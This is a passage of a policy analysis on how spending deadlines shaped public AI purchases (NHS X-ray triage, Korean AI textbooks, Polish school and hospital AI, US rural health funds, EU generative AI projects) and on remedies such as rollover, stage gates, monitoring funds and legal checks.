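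Staff can be pleased with a tool that makes no measurable difference to diagnosis. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, another study of AI sorting in the NHS, the staff interviewed thought the software had largely succeeded in shortening the wait between X-ray and CT scan, although some of their colleagues refused to use it. Those interviewed may have been right about their own hospital, particularly if it had CT slots free. But the trial was designed to show what would have happened without the software, which interviews can't do.

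### Every trust by 2029

In June 2026, less than three months after the trial's results came out, the government announced £20 million to put AI X-ray tools into every NHS trust in England by 2029. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls the technology "proven" and says that more than 4 million patients have already received a faster diagnosis or all-clear. Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) says, more cautiously, that the tools had supported the assessment of more than 4 million patients. The difference matters because a tool that sorts a queue moves some patients forward and others back, so it can't speed up everyone's result unless the reading itself gets faster.

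The government also says that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". An average for all scans is normally lower than the figure for the hardest ones, with or without AI. If the old average was five days, the tools have saved one day. If Woznitza is right about the bottleneck, even getting reports four days sooner would not bring diagnosis forward. Several organisations that welcomed the announcement did so with conditions. Cancer Research UK said that AI could speed up diagnosis only with enough staff and capacity and "well-designed pathways".

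The new timetable is much more sensible than the old one. Read strictly, "by 2029" means the end of 2028, which gives hospitals about 30 months, compared with six in 2023. That is enough for the schedule above, with some months to spare, if the tenders start promptly. It may still be tight, because the remaining hospitals include those that didn't apply or didn't win last time, and they may be less ready.

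The new round offers about as much money per trust as the first, which came to roughly £318,000 each, though awards varied. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Diagnostic services in Cheshire and Merseyside win funding* puts that region's share at up to £1.2 million for nine trusts, or about £133,000 each. If all of the new £20 million goes to the 58 acute trusts that the first round left out, each gets about £345,000. Hospitals also have to pay for the software every year they use it, and Evans and colleagues warn of a "cliff-edge" when several short contracts end together. They add that the cost of long-term monitoring is still poorly understood. A hospital short of money in year four could keep the licence and drop the monitoring without patients noticing.

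The evaluators' summary, the Nuffield Trust's *AI chest imaging in the NHS (an evaluation)* (2026), concludes that the tools show promise for wider use but that the NHS needs better resourcing and a better understanding of their effect on patients. The first round could have been limited to hospitals able to measure that effect, though it wasn't. A programme that covers every trust doesn't have that option, so it will have to either bring hospitals with poor data up to standard before they launch or accept that they will be running software whose mistakes they can't count.

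## Other AI programmes run against a date

England's hospitals missed their launch date by about a year and kept their money. Other governments have run AI programmes against dates that were harder to ignore. In South Korea, a ministry had announced a launch date and could have postponed it, with some political embarrassment. In Poland and the United States, the funding itself had a deadline, so an office that missed it would have to find other funds or drop the project. A group of EU projects has until 2029 or 2030, and their critics worry less about haste than about paying for projects that are AI in name only.

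### A textbook due in March 2025

In January 2023 South Korea's education ministry announced that schools would begin using AI digital textbooks in 2025. The government hoped the software would adapt lessons to each pupil and reduce teachers' workloads. The deadline did not come from an expiring grant. State auditors found in December 2025 that the ministry had made the decision in seven internal meetings, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Pushed Forward Without Feedback or Pilot Program*. The ministry also held 22 forums, workshops and similar meetings, but it didn't ask pupils, parents or teachers whether schools should adopt the textbooks, when they should start, or whether to make them compulsory.

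The ministry invited publishers to submit textbooks on 31 August 2023, 18 months before the school year in which pupils were to use them. Rest of World, a technology news site, quotes figures from Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker who opposed the programme. By her count, a printed textbook takes 33 months, with 18 for development, nine for review and six for preparation for schools. The AI textbooks got 12 months for development, three for review and three for preparation, which used all 18 months available. On the print timetable they would have been ready at the end of May 2026, and pupils would have first used them in March 2027.

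The ministry sent publishers the main technical specifications only in December 2023, when at least a quarter of their 12-month development time had passed, and the publishers had to redesign what they had built. The auditors thought this had put the schedule and the quality at risk.

Reviewers checked each book, though only for three months. The ministry wrote guidelines on pupils' data and, after hearing objections, held back the textbooks for Korean and home economics and postponed those for social studies and science until 2027, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). It also set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers. But it never ran a pilot, which, unlike these other measures, could have shown whether teachers would want the product.

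In January 2025, as opposition grew in the National Assembly, the ministry let each school decide whether to use the textbooks that year. Auditors found that in the schools that opted in, an average of 60% of pupils never logged in from March to May, and 8.1% used the software on more than ten days. Of 513 English and maths teachers surveyed in July, 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped using them.

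In August 2025 the Assembly stripped the software of its official textbook status, a heavy blow to the previous president's main education reform (Choi, 2025, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*). About 2,100 schools were still signed up later that year, half the earlier number. Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* puts the cost at more than 1.2 trillion won (£650 million) of public money and another 800 billion won from the publishers, and describes lessons disrupted by glitches and factual errors.

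The deadline clearly left no room for a pilot, and it explains the short review. Teachers interviewed by Kwon, who reported the Rest of World story, also blamed the rush. One of them had liked the textbooks, which saved him time and helped his weaker pupils, but still said the programme "failed because everything was rushed".

Other causes had nothing to do with speed. When the auditors' survey asked teachers why they didn't use the software, the most common answer, given by 53%, was that it offered little more than a paper textbook on a screen. Another year of development might not have fixed that. Some teachers may also have seen no point in learning a system that the Assembly seemed likely to abolish. On the auditors' evidence, I think the deadline did the most harm by preventing a small trial in 2024 or 2025, which would have produced the same complaint from a few dozen schools before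 the government had paid for thousands.

### Twelve thousand classrooms in a summer

Poland bought AI for its schools with money that would expire. Polskie Radio reported that the country could draw €54.7 billion from the EU recovery fund but had to finish its projects by August 2026. One of the largest was a plan to give 12,000 schools an "AI lab". NASK, a state research institute, ran the tender for the digital ministry, with a budget of 1.86 billion zloty (€437 million).

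Warsaw Business Journal's *NASK Institute announces tender for purchase of 16,000 AI labs for schools* reported that the equipment was meant for the 2025/26 school year and that NASK would award the contracts on price alone. The process then stalled. NASK and the ministry reported one bidder to prosecutors over certificates they suspected were not authentic, and the company denied the allegation. Poland then had six months left and risked losing the money, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *IT tender for school equipment under investigation by prosecutor's office*.

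Suteniec (2026) reported in *NASK dostarczył do szkół sprzęt IT za prawie 2 mld zł* that suppliers had delivered all 12,000 labs by 1 August 2026, slightly early, and that NASK was checking the delivery records and settling the last bills. NASK's tender for science and technology labs, which had the same deadline, ran late, and the government cut the number it would buy.

Before buying the equipment, the government put the list out to public consultation, and head teachers, teachers and local authorities could comment, according to gov.pl, the state's website. There had also been a limited trial, which Intel's *The future of education is now in Poland with AI lab* (2025) describes as a model classroom that Intel and Google set up with a partner in one public school. Intel reported encouraging results, but it sells chips for such classrooms, and results from one school are weak evidence of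 how the equipment would work in 12,000 schools.

Notes from Poland's *Poland to equip 12,000 schools with AI labs* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only 55% of schools had a computer for every six pupils and 27% had no Wi-Fi. Each lab comes with a wireless access point, which helps, but someone has to maintain it. In September, Interia Biznes' *1,65 mld zł na sprzęt to za mało* reported trade unions' warning that schools had no technicians on staff to look after their new equipment.

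Training is harder to judge. Around 13,000 teachers had joined digital training since the previous autumn, or about one for each lab. In September, after the equipment had arrived, the Copernicus Science Centre in Warsaw opened a free course on using AI with pupils. Pawłowska (2026) reported in *Bezpłatny kurs AI dla nauczycieli* that the course had 500 places, which is one for every 24 labs.

The most serious complaint so far, made in a petition to the ministry, is that the software may process users' data online, contrary to the terms of the tender. *Wątpliwości w gigaprzetargu IT na Laboratoria AI* (Suteniec, 2026) reported the petition in November. The software was already in the schools by the time anyone raised the issue in public. The petitioner has professional ties to a firm that had sought the contract, so he isn't neutral, and both the ministry and the software's maker say that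 nothing is wrong. Technicians could largely settle the question by recording what the software sends out from a few school networks.

The deadline is not clearly to blame for this, although Suteniec stresses the time pressure. NASK chose to award on price at the start, when it still had a year, and public buyers of laptops often do so without any deadline. The deadline most clearly affected delivery, since without it a tender this contentious could have dragged on for another year.

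### Scan readers with two weeks to arrive

The same fund paid for an AI system in Polish hospitals, where mistakes can do more harm. The state e-health agency, Centrum e-Zdrowia, is building a central platform to which hospitals can send scans for AI analysis. A hospital needs to connect only once to use models from several suppliers, which should avoid the repeated installation work that slowed English hospitals.

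The agency started in reasonable time. Centrum e-Zdrowia's *Opis przedmiotu zamówienia* (2025), a specification for the AI models and the software to run them, dates from July 2025. Five months later the trade magazine OSOZ Polska (2025) wrote that the agency couldn't keep up with its new projects once the recovery money arrived, and that hospitals were still waiting for the platform and knew little about it. This illustrates the capacity view, since the money had grown faster than the agency that had to spend it.

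In March 2026 the health ministry moved the dates. *Aktualizacja harmonogramu realizacji Inwestycji D1.1.2 Transformacja cyfrowa opieki zdrowotnej KPO* (gov.pl, 2026) lists the old and new dates, and the last row of the table is calculated from them.

| Step | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's technology ready | 31 March | 31 May |
| Hospitals finish their projects | 31 May | 15 July |
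| Last date for eligible costs | 30 June | 31 August |
| Time hospitals have once the technology is ready | 61 days | 45 days |

The agency got two more months and the hospitals six more weeks. Because the hospitals' work came second, they had 16 fewer days to connect to a finished system. The ministry could not extend the final deadline any further because the fund closed on 31 August.

The tender for the models ran late as well. Centrum e-Zdrowia's *Dostawa, wdrożenie oraz utrzymanie Modeli Sztucznej Inteligencji (SI)* (2026) covers five models, for chest CT scans, brain scans, broken bones, mammograms and chest X-rays, at an estimated 151 million zloty before tax. Suppliers had to deliver within two weeks of signing and by 27 March at the latest. The agency published the result on 11 June, 11 weeks after that deadline, though it may have signed some weeks earlier because EU rules give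 buyers a month to publish. Even if it did, hospitals had at most about nine weeks before their own deadline. In England, getting from contract to first use took between two and nine months.

Nobody can write and test a medical AI model in two weeks, so the agency asked for finished products certified under EU medical device law. That was a sensible way to handle a short deadline, but the way it compared the products is more doubtful. Price counted for 60 points out of 100, extra functions for 10, and three measures of accuracy for 10 each. One of the three was sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model finds. The agency scored the figures that bidders declared for their own models and rejected any below 75%. A model with 75% sensitivity would miss 25 cancers in every 100.

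The price formula also made declared accuracy count for more than it appears to. The agency would pay at most just over 50 million zloty for the chest CT model. A bid 10% below that ceiling earned 54.3 of the 60 price points, and a bid at half the ceiling earned all 60, so cutting the price by a further 20 million zloty gained less than six points. Declaring the highest sensitivity of any bidder, instead of the minimum, gained ten. Suppliers therefore had good reason to submit their most flattering trial result, and the hospitals in that trial may have had little in common with a county hospital in Poland.

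The haste probably didn't cause this weakness, since English panels also scored what suppliers wrote about themselves. The effect of the date is clearer in the hospitals. WWCOiT im. M. Kopernika w Łodzi (2026), a hospital in Łódź, bought software to connect to the platform through an accelerated tender, which gives suppliers less time to bid. It justified this by citing its recovery fund agreement.

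By July, according to Centrum e-Zdrowia (2026), leading radiologists had helped choose the uses and write the requirements, and the agency had surveyed other radiologists, tested how easy the system was to use, and planned training and a helpline. Doctors keep full responsibility for every report, and scans must have patients' personal details removed before they reach a model. The agency had also written an acceptance test with the stated purpose of confirming that the project met the indicator required by the recovery fund. Such a test does not necessarily measure the models' error rate on Polish patients.

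The agency promises patients faster diagnosis because the AI will move urgent scans up the queue. The English LungIMPACT trial found no such gain for chest X-rays ordered by family doctors. The Polish platform also covers strokes and blood clots in the lung, where an hour matters far more, so the promise may hold there.

In its preliminary assessment of Poland's last payment request, the Commission faulted only some unfinished ports. If the request included the hospital platform, the platform passed. That would settle the funding but would not show how many radiologists use the platform.

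### Ten months to sign

The American Rural Health Transformation Program has a similar deadline, but it is for signing the agreements that commit the money. *States Race To Launch Rural Health Transformation Plans* (Tribble, Zionts and Rosenfeld, 2026) reports that in late December 2025 the federal government told all 50 states what they would get, at least $147 million each. Within eight months, states had to revise their budgets, begin spending and show that the money was doing some good. KPMG's *The race to obligate* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the deadline for committing the money.

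Based on timings from England, preparing and running a tender for AI takes about 11 months, so a state that started from nothing on the day of its award would have missed the ten-month deadline for committing the money by about a month. States could avoid this by passing the money to a hospital or university as a grant, if the grant agreement counts as the commitment. The hospital or university would then run the tender and have what remained of the following year to spend the money.

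The states' plans did little to prepare them to spend the money. Healthcare Innovation's *States Scramble to Create Rural Health Transformation Plans* quotes a *Health Affairs* article that criticised the few months allowed for both applications and federal approval. Manatt, a law and consulting firm that follows the program, says in *Rural Health Transformation Program* that many applications described broad initiatives only at a high level, and that states were still working out who could receive money and for what. It lists balancing fast spending with thoughtful investment first among the states' early problems.

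Federal officials did check the plans. They refused to let Maine use part of its $190 million to help pay for treating low-income uninsured patients, according to KFF Health News' *Rural Health Payout*. But that check was on what the money was for, and a plan to buy an untested AI tool could easily pass it, since technology is one of the program's stated goals.

An interviewee in Shastri and Beck's *Trump administration rolls out rural health funding with strings attached* said that rural providers worried about meeting payroll at the end of the month, which made real innovation almost impossible. Steadier income would help such providers more than a later deadline.

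The program is included in this comparison because its deadline visibly shaped how states planned. The first commitment date passed only in October, so any AI bought under the program is too new to judge for quality or safety.

### AI in name only

A hurried buyer may end up with a poor AI system, or with a product that is AI in little more than name. Egle Markeviciute raised the second risk about EU money in an August 2026 commentary, *Can the EU's GenAI ambitions survive contact with reality?*, which Euronews republished from the site EU Tech Loop. Markeviciute (2026) warns of a wave of "AI-washing", meaning projects that promise innovation and deliver little, as she says some earlier EU-backed schemes did. She wants strict oversight and a larger role for European companies that have built AI systems.

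Her examples are three new projects to bring generative AI into public offices. Together they cost €36.8 million, half of it from the EU. One, led by Italy, will help authorities anticipate floods and droughts and inform the public about them. Eunomia AI, led by Spain with 13 other countries, is to put AI into 25 public administrations and at least 15 services. EuropAI, led by the Netherlands, will let governments build, test and share tools for tasks such as simplifying laws and answering citizens' questions.

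The people who run the funds have not answered the charge directly, but their accounts contain a partial answer. The EuropAI team says it is building on a Danish platform that already serves more than 28,000 employees and on a Dutch government chat tool, and that the ready-made tools on offer have been piloted. It also plans compliance checks, which it compares to nutrition labels. The European Commission's *GenAI meets public administrations* describes an event for would-be applicants where participants discussed data quality, technical integration, shortages of skilled staff and ways to reduce the risks. Politis' *Can the EU's Generative AI Drive Deliver Real Results?* adds the general defence that large projects across several countries need room to experiment.

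These are good reasons to think that the projects contain real AI, but they don't show that it will be useful, which is the other concern. The best evidence of usefulness here is a platform that serves 28,000 employees, though that figure doesn't show how often they use it or for what.

Haste is unlikely to cause problems in these three projects, because two run until June 2029 and the third until June 2030. Eunomia AI expects its first pilots in about a year and a half, which leaves it more than a year to correct any problems they reveal, whereas Korea's education ministry did not allow itself a comparable period for corrections.

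The label fits the other programmes better than the ones Markeviciute wrote about. More than half of the Korean teachers who explained why they avoided the AI textbook considered it a digital copy of the paper one. Each of Poland's AI labs consists of 16 laptops, a charging cabinet, a large screen, a camera, network equipment, a central unit for AI services and some software. Most of this would suit any computer class, and Suteniec describes the order as equipment for school computer rooms. For schools that were short of computers, the 192,000 laptops may be the most useful part of the programme. But the ministry's count of 12,000 AI labs gives little indication of how much pupils use AI.

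Spending deadlines could encourage officials to buy physical goods and call them AI, because the delivery of goods is easy to prove before a deadline and the grant is for AI. There is no direct proof of this motive in any of the programmes, and politicians like the AI label even when no money is about to expire.

Outsiders can't easily find out how common the problem is. The European Commission says it plans to spend close to €700 million on its generative AI initiative alone, through three separate funding programmes. Open Future (2026), a think tank, asks where EU money for AI comes from, how anyone could track it, and what stays hidden. *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?*, published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that includes Open Future, argues that without more transparency nobody can tell whether the spending turns into public value. Both organisations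 campaign on the subject, but the lack of transparency they describe also affects the Commission, which can't easily disprove AI-washing with records that critics can't use to prove it.

### The programmes side by side

None of these programmes met a firm date and also showed beforehand that its AI worked for the people who would use it. The Polish classroom programme comes closest. The government consulted on the equipment and the suppliers delivered on time, but the dispute over pupils' data is still unresolved.

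| Programme | Date, and who set it | Checks before launch | What happened | Did the date cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI textbooks | March 2025, a political launch date set by the ministry | Short review, data guidelines, no pilot | 60% of pupils never logged in, and the textbooks lost official status | Partly. It ruled out a pilot, but many teachers saw no benefit in the product |
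| Poland: AI classrooms | Summer 2026, set by the EU recovery fund | Public consultation on equipment, price-only tender | All 12,000 arrived on time. Dispute over data | Yes for prompt delivery, unclear for the dispute |
| Poland: hospital AI platform | Summer 2026, set by the EU recovery fund | Certified models, declared accuracy, acceptance test | Tender late, hospitals' time cut | Yes for the squeeze on hospitals. Effect on patients unknown |
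| United States: rural health money | 30 October 2026, set by the federal program | Federal review of how states would use the money | Too early to judge any AI | Yes for hurried planning. Nothing yet on AI |
| EU: generative AI in public offices | June 2029 and June 2030, set for each project | Some tools already in use, pilots planned | Just beginning | No sign of haste |

The Korean case is the best documented because the National Assembly, where opposition to the textbooks had been growing, asked for an audit in February 2025, a month before pupils were due to start using them. A ministry that rushed out an AI system without a political fight might never have been audited, so audited programmes probably include a disproportionate share of politically disputed ones. The Polish cases share a government, a fund and a closing date, so they are closer to one observation than two.

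In Korea, a ministry under no financial pressure dropped the pilot to keep a date it had chosen itself, so expiring money isn't the only cause of rushed AI. Five cases can't establish how often programmes are rushed to meet a date, or whether the same officials would have tested more with another year.

If Korea's social studies and science textbooks had gone ahead in 2027 as planned, researchers could have compared them with the English and maths textbooks, which had two years less preparation time. The August 2025 law prevented this. Poland may still offer a weaker test. Roughly 9,000 of its schools did not get an AI lab, and if the ministry publishes how it chose the 12,000 that did, researchers could compare similar schools with and without labs. This would show whether the labs help pupils, but not whether a less hurried programme would have bought something better.

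## Ways to spend on time without skipping checks

A funder can prevent a rushed launch and still keep the spending deadline by changing what an office must finish by that date or what it loses by missing it. Economists have studied one such remedy, rollover, fairly closely. The case for the others rests mostly on reasoning and a few examples.

### Ten million euros and three months

Suppose a benefits office has €10 million that it must spend within three months. It wants to buy an AI system that sorts claims, but nobody has tested the system on the office's own past claims. A proper test takes six months and costs €0.5 million in staff time. All the figures here are invented.

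The office thinks the system has a 60% chance of working. If it works, it brings benefits worth €20 million. If it doesn't, it does €10 million of damage through wrongly stopped payments, appeals and repairs. Launching now is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10, or €8 million, before counting the system's price. If the office tests first, a working system starts later and brings only €19 million. If the system fails the test, the office can spend the €10 million it would have cost on another project that brings benefits worth the same amount. After subtracting €0.5 million for the test, testing first is worth 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 10 − 0.5, or €14.9 million, but only if the office still has the money when the test ends.

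The table shows each choice's value to the office in millions of euros. Under the stage gate, the funder keeps the money available during the test, pays for the system only if it passes, and lets the office spend the money elsewhere if it fails.

| Choice | Hard expiry | Rollover | Stage gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, untested | 8 | 8 | Not allowed |
| Wait, test, then decide | −0.5 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
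| Stop now | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the funds expire at a fixed deadline, the office launches. Taxpayers pay €10 million for something worth €8 million, so they would have been better off if the office had stopped and returned the money. The office should also look for other purchases it could complete in time. If it needs new computers anyway and they are worth more than €8 million to it, it should buy those instead.

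The best choice also depends on how likely the system is to work. With a hard expiry, the office gains from launching without a test if it thinks the chance of success is above one in three, but taxpayers gain only if the chance is above two in three. Between those points, the deadline leads to launches that taxpayers would be better off without. Above about 93%, launching at once is best even with rollover, because the test costs more than it is likely to save. A tool that has worked in many similar offices might reach that level. At a 60% chance of success, an imperfect test changes the result little. If it missed one faulty system in five, waiting would still be worth €13.3 million.

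Rollover and the stage gate lead to the same choice here because this office counts the damage to claimants as its own loss. If the office ignored that damage and its minister valued a launch before an election at €4 million, launching untested would be worth €16 million to the office. It would then launch even with rollover, and only the gate would prevent it. South Korea's textbook programme, which had no expiring money, was closer to this case.

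### Letting offices keep what they don't spend

The evidence is best for rollover, because the US Justice Department's IT spending showed no year-end rush once the department could keep its unspent money. The size of the benefit is less certain. In a simulation, Liebman and Mahoney estimated a gain of up to 13% of spending. Agencies that saw only a 25% chance of keeping their savings still produced more than half of the full gain, and a one-month grace period produced 41% of it.

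The benefits office needs more confidence than that. Its untested system is still worth €8 million to it, whereas many agencies in the simulation had little left worth buying. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the office believes it has at least a 55% chance of keeping the money. A four-month grace period would be enough for the office, though. Three of the test's six months fall before the deadline, so it could finish the test in the next three and have a month left to sign the contract.

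The main objection to carry-overs is that savings attract attention. In 2008 Senator Tom Coburn complained that the Justice Department ended every year with billions of unspent dollars and rolled them over instead of returning them to taxpayers. Finance ministries also worry that many offices will spend their savings in the same year and break the budget. But if finance ministries limit carry-overs too tightly, offices stop trusting that they can save money for later. In Austria, uncertainty about whether ministries could carry money over and use it later seems to have caused year-end spending.

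The Mercatus Center proposes a pilot in which agencies could roll over up to 5% of their contract budget. Each part of an agency would have its own account, so only the part that saved money could spend it. The cap would help large offices most, however. The benefits office could keep all of its €10 million only if its contract budget were at least €200 million. A small office that buys one big system every ten years would lose most of its unspent money, so a cap for AI projects would work better if it applied to the project rather than the yearly budget.

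### Splitting a project at the deadline

In June 2025, with about a year and a half left in the recovery fund, members of the European Parliament had asked for a partial extension, but the European Commission urged governments to speed up and offered them ways to avoid losing money, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission suggests options to help Member States*. *Questions and answers on the implementation of NextGenerationEU* included options to split a project and continue it with national money or another EU fund, to expand projects that were going well, or to put money into investment funds and company shares. The last two would protect a country's allocation but would not help a hospital whose system was late.

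An AI project can be split fairly naturally after the local test. Before the deadline, the office pays for cleaning its data, connecting the system and testing it, then pays for the launch from the next budget if the test went well. Regional programmes have long split road and sewer projects this way, but nobody seems to have compared the quality of split projects with that of rushed ones.

Splitting fails if the second half never gets its money. The office then has a test report and no system, though that is still cheaper than a bad launch. Splitting can also cause accounting problems. The European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 09/2026* (2026), on the proposed fund for 2028 to 2034, warns that the risk of paying twice for the same work is higher in years when the old and new funds overlap. Under the proposal, a project qualifies only if it starts after 1 January 2028, and the auditors want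 the start defined as the first binding contract. An office that signed one contract in 2027 for both halves might then be unable to charge the second half to the new fund. Signing two contracts would avoid this and give the office a convenient point to stop, but it might mean a second tender and perhaps a different supplier.

### Paying for people before software

The benefits office got into difficulty because it had not started its test earlier. If it had finished a test before the final months, with time to find another project if the system failed, its €10 million would have been worth €15.5 million to it, after subtracting the half a million in staff time for the test. That is €7.5 million more than it would have been worth with an untested launch.

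Funders can encourage this by releasing money for staff, data and tender documents first, and for systems later. Hospitals in England did better when they had dedicated project managers, and the US paid for regional centres that helped small practices choose and install electronic records. But funding administration doesn't always improve it. According to Apelblat, governments largely missed the chance the recovery fund gave them to fix long-standing weaknesses in public administration.

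Governments also sometimes buy AI while cutting the staff who should monitor it. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department describes this problem in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). Human review is easy to promise in a grant application, but it takes paid staff hours every week for as long as the system runs.

Temporary grants are a poor way to pay permanent staff. People hired for a two-year programme leave when it ends, and often they are the only ones who know how the system behaves. A shared team could reduce this problem, since one group of testers could serve ten hospitals and move between grants. Some training is also legally required, so funders could pay for it as a necessary expense. EU organisations that use AI must already take steps to develop the AI literacy of the staff who operate it, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

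### A gate that lets a project stop

A stage gate protects people only if the project can fail it. If the benefits office loses its €10 million when the system fails the test, its staff have a strong reason to choose easy test cases or describe a poor result generously. If the office can use the money elsewhere, it loses much less by reporting a failure honestly. The funder should therefore pay for the finished test whether or not the system passes, and someone outside the project should judge the result.

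Gates also slow down good projects, the usual complaint about them. With the numbers above, a gate on a system with a 95% chance of working would cost about €0.5 million, mostly because of the later start. On a system with a 60% chance, it would gain €6.9 million. A funder who can't tell the two systems apart would do better to require the test for both.

There is little direct evidence of how well these methods work. The US Department of Energy kept its gates after the stimulus ended, which suggests that its managers found them useful but doesn't measure their effect. The closest equivalent in the EU's plans for 2028 to 2034 works differently. According to the European Court of Auditors, governments could receive money for early steps such as signing a contract, but the Commission could recover it if they missed the final step. This would close the gap in the recovery fund, which let governments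 collect the early payments and then abandon the project.

But the same rule could penalize a sensible decision to stop. Suppose a ministry receives €4 million when it signs for an AI system and is due €6 million when it launches. If the test goes badly and the ministry cancels, it may have to repay the €4 million. If it launches anyway, it keeps that money and collects the other €6 million. The proposal does let governments amend their plans when they run into difficulties, which may help the ministry avoid this problem. For AI, it would be simpler to state in advance that a failed test, honestly reported, ends the project without repayment.

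### Paying for results

A funder could instead pay for what changes, such as fewer wrong decisions or faster payments to claimants. Italy's shorter court cases are the most encouraging example so far, though without a comparison. Funders still pay mostly for outputs. The Brussels Times' *EU delays €548m to Slovakia over missed targets on parks and wind* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission found Slovakia had met 26 of the 28 steps in a €548 million request. Commissioning a supercomputer counted as meeting a step, regardless of how researchers later use it. Slovakia fell short on zoning its national parks because it had not given all vulnerable areas the highest protection. So the Commission can examine the substance of a step if the step describes it.

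Paying for results is harder because they depend partly on luck and often arrive after the fund has closed. Small offices may also be unable to take the risk of not being paid, and somebody has to collect evidence of the results.

Holding back a small part of the money until an outsider has measured the results is a reasonable compromise, but it is weak on its own. If the funder held back €1 million from the benefits office until the system was shown to work, the value of an untested launch would fall only from €8 million to €7.6 million, so the office would still launch. Holding money back works better as an addition to the gate, because it gives the office a reason to keep improving the system after launch.

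### Money after the last day

Most grants end when monitoring begins, so a funder could reserve part of a grant for two or three years of error tracking, or pay an independent evaluator directly. Because England's evaluation continued well past the planned launch, it was able to show that many hospitals were badly prepared to measure their tools' effects. No study has compared programmes that reserve money for monitoring with programmes that don't.

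Treasuries dislike open-ended bills, and they have reason to distrust grants for running costs because a government can use them to pay for things it already funds. The European Court of Auditors notes that the recovery fund and, until 2020, the regional funds had clear rules against replacing regular national spending with EU money. The proposal for 2028 to 2034 has no similar rule. That might make it easier to pay for monitoring, but it might also let ministries charge existing salaries to the EU. A fixed sum with an end date, paid to someone other than the office, would limit this abuse, but somebody would still have to pay for monitoring in year six.

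### Legal checks that apply whatever the budget

In the EU, the AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among them, which would include most systems that decide on benefits. Suppliers will have to manage risks, document the system and show that it meets the rules before they sell it. Offices that use it will have to monitor it, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

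These duties have not started yet. In 2026 the EU's legislators moved the date for stand-alone systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI embedded in products under EU safety law, which included medical devices under the original Act, start on 2 August 2028. The delay was partly due to late technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk AI by October 2026. Suppliers who follow a published standard can presume they comply with the matching rules, so without standards each would have had to work out compliance alone.

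The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start four weeks before the recovery fund's final date. An office that finished such a system with recovery money in August 2026 would have had to meet both deadlines. Because the duties were delayed, it can run the system for at least 15 months before they begin. The Act also gives a grace period to some systems already on the market by then, and the 2026 changes clarified who benefits. An office may therefore have a legal as well as a financial reason to launch early.

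The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires an organisation to carry out a risk assessment before it handles personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. Systems that read medical scans or sort benefit claims usually require one. If serious risks remain after the assessment, the organisation must consult the national data-protection authority. The authority has eight weeks to respond and can take six more, so the consultation can last 14 weeks, one more than the benefits office has.

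US federal agencies work under a memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office. It gave them until April 2026 to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that diagnosing patients and deciding on benefits fall into this group. Before launch, an agency must do the following:

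- Test the system in a way that reflects real use. If the supplier won't share the code, the agency can feed the system cases and study the answers.
- Write an impact assessment covering the expected benefits, the data, the costs, and the effects on privacy and civil rights.
- Have someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system review the assessment.
- Get a signature from the person who accepts the remaining risk.

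After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give people a human review and a chance to appeal. If it can't meet the requirements, it must safely stop using the AI. Requiring a signature is promising because the checks that held up best in English hospitals were those a named person had to sign.

The memorandum allows two exceptions to its required practices. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, though the agency must still follow the practices where it can. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Losing an expiring budget isn't grounds for a waiver, although an official could argue that a critical service depends on the purchase. The memorandum binds only federal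 agencies, so a rural hospital that buys AI with federal grant money doesn't have to follow it.

### Waivers and paperwork

Several US agencies have loosened these checks or applied them poorly, but none of the cases below is known to involve money about to expire. In the most striking case, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of its AI directive, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objects that no privacy or civil rights office reviews the waivers and they have no expiry date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to high-impact uses. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy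 institute, expects a determined official to find a justification anyway.

The earlier version of the same directive made the department's privacy chief responsible for ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but the new version requires only compliance with them. This shifts the privacy chief's job from judging what a system does to checking that it follows the rules, which is what critics of formal compliance fear.

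In a milder case, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes inconsistent records of data-quality checks on the US tax agency's high-impact AI, so outsiders can't tell whether staff did the checks. An agency can also keep a use off the high-impact list by deciding that it doesn't qualify. The federal personnel office has said that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026). That may be correct where people really make the decision, but it depends heavily on the agency's own account of how much its staff rely on the software.

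Political pressure to adopt AI quickly and staff shortages explain these cases at least as well as a budget deadline would. The better evidence linking formal compliance to a spending deadline comes from Poland, where the e-health agency built its acceptance test around the recovery fund's indicator. Even there, nobody has shown that the agency would have tested more with another year.

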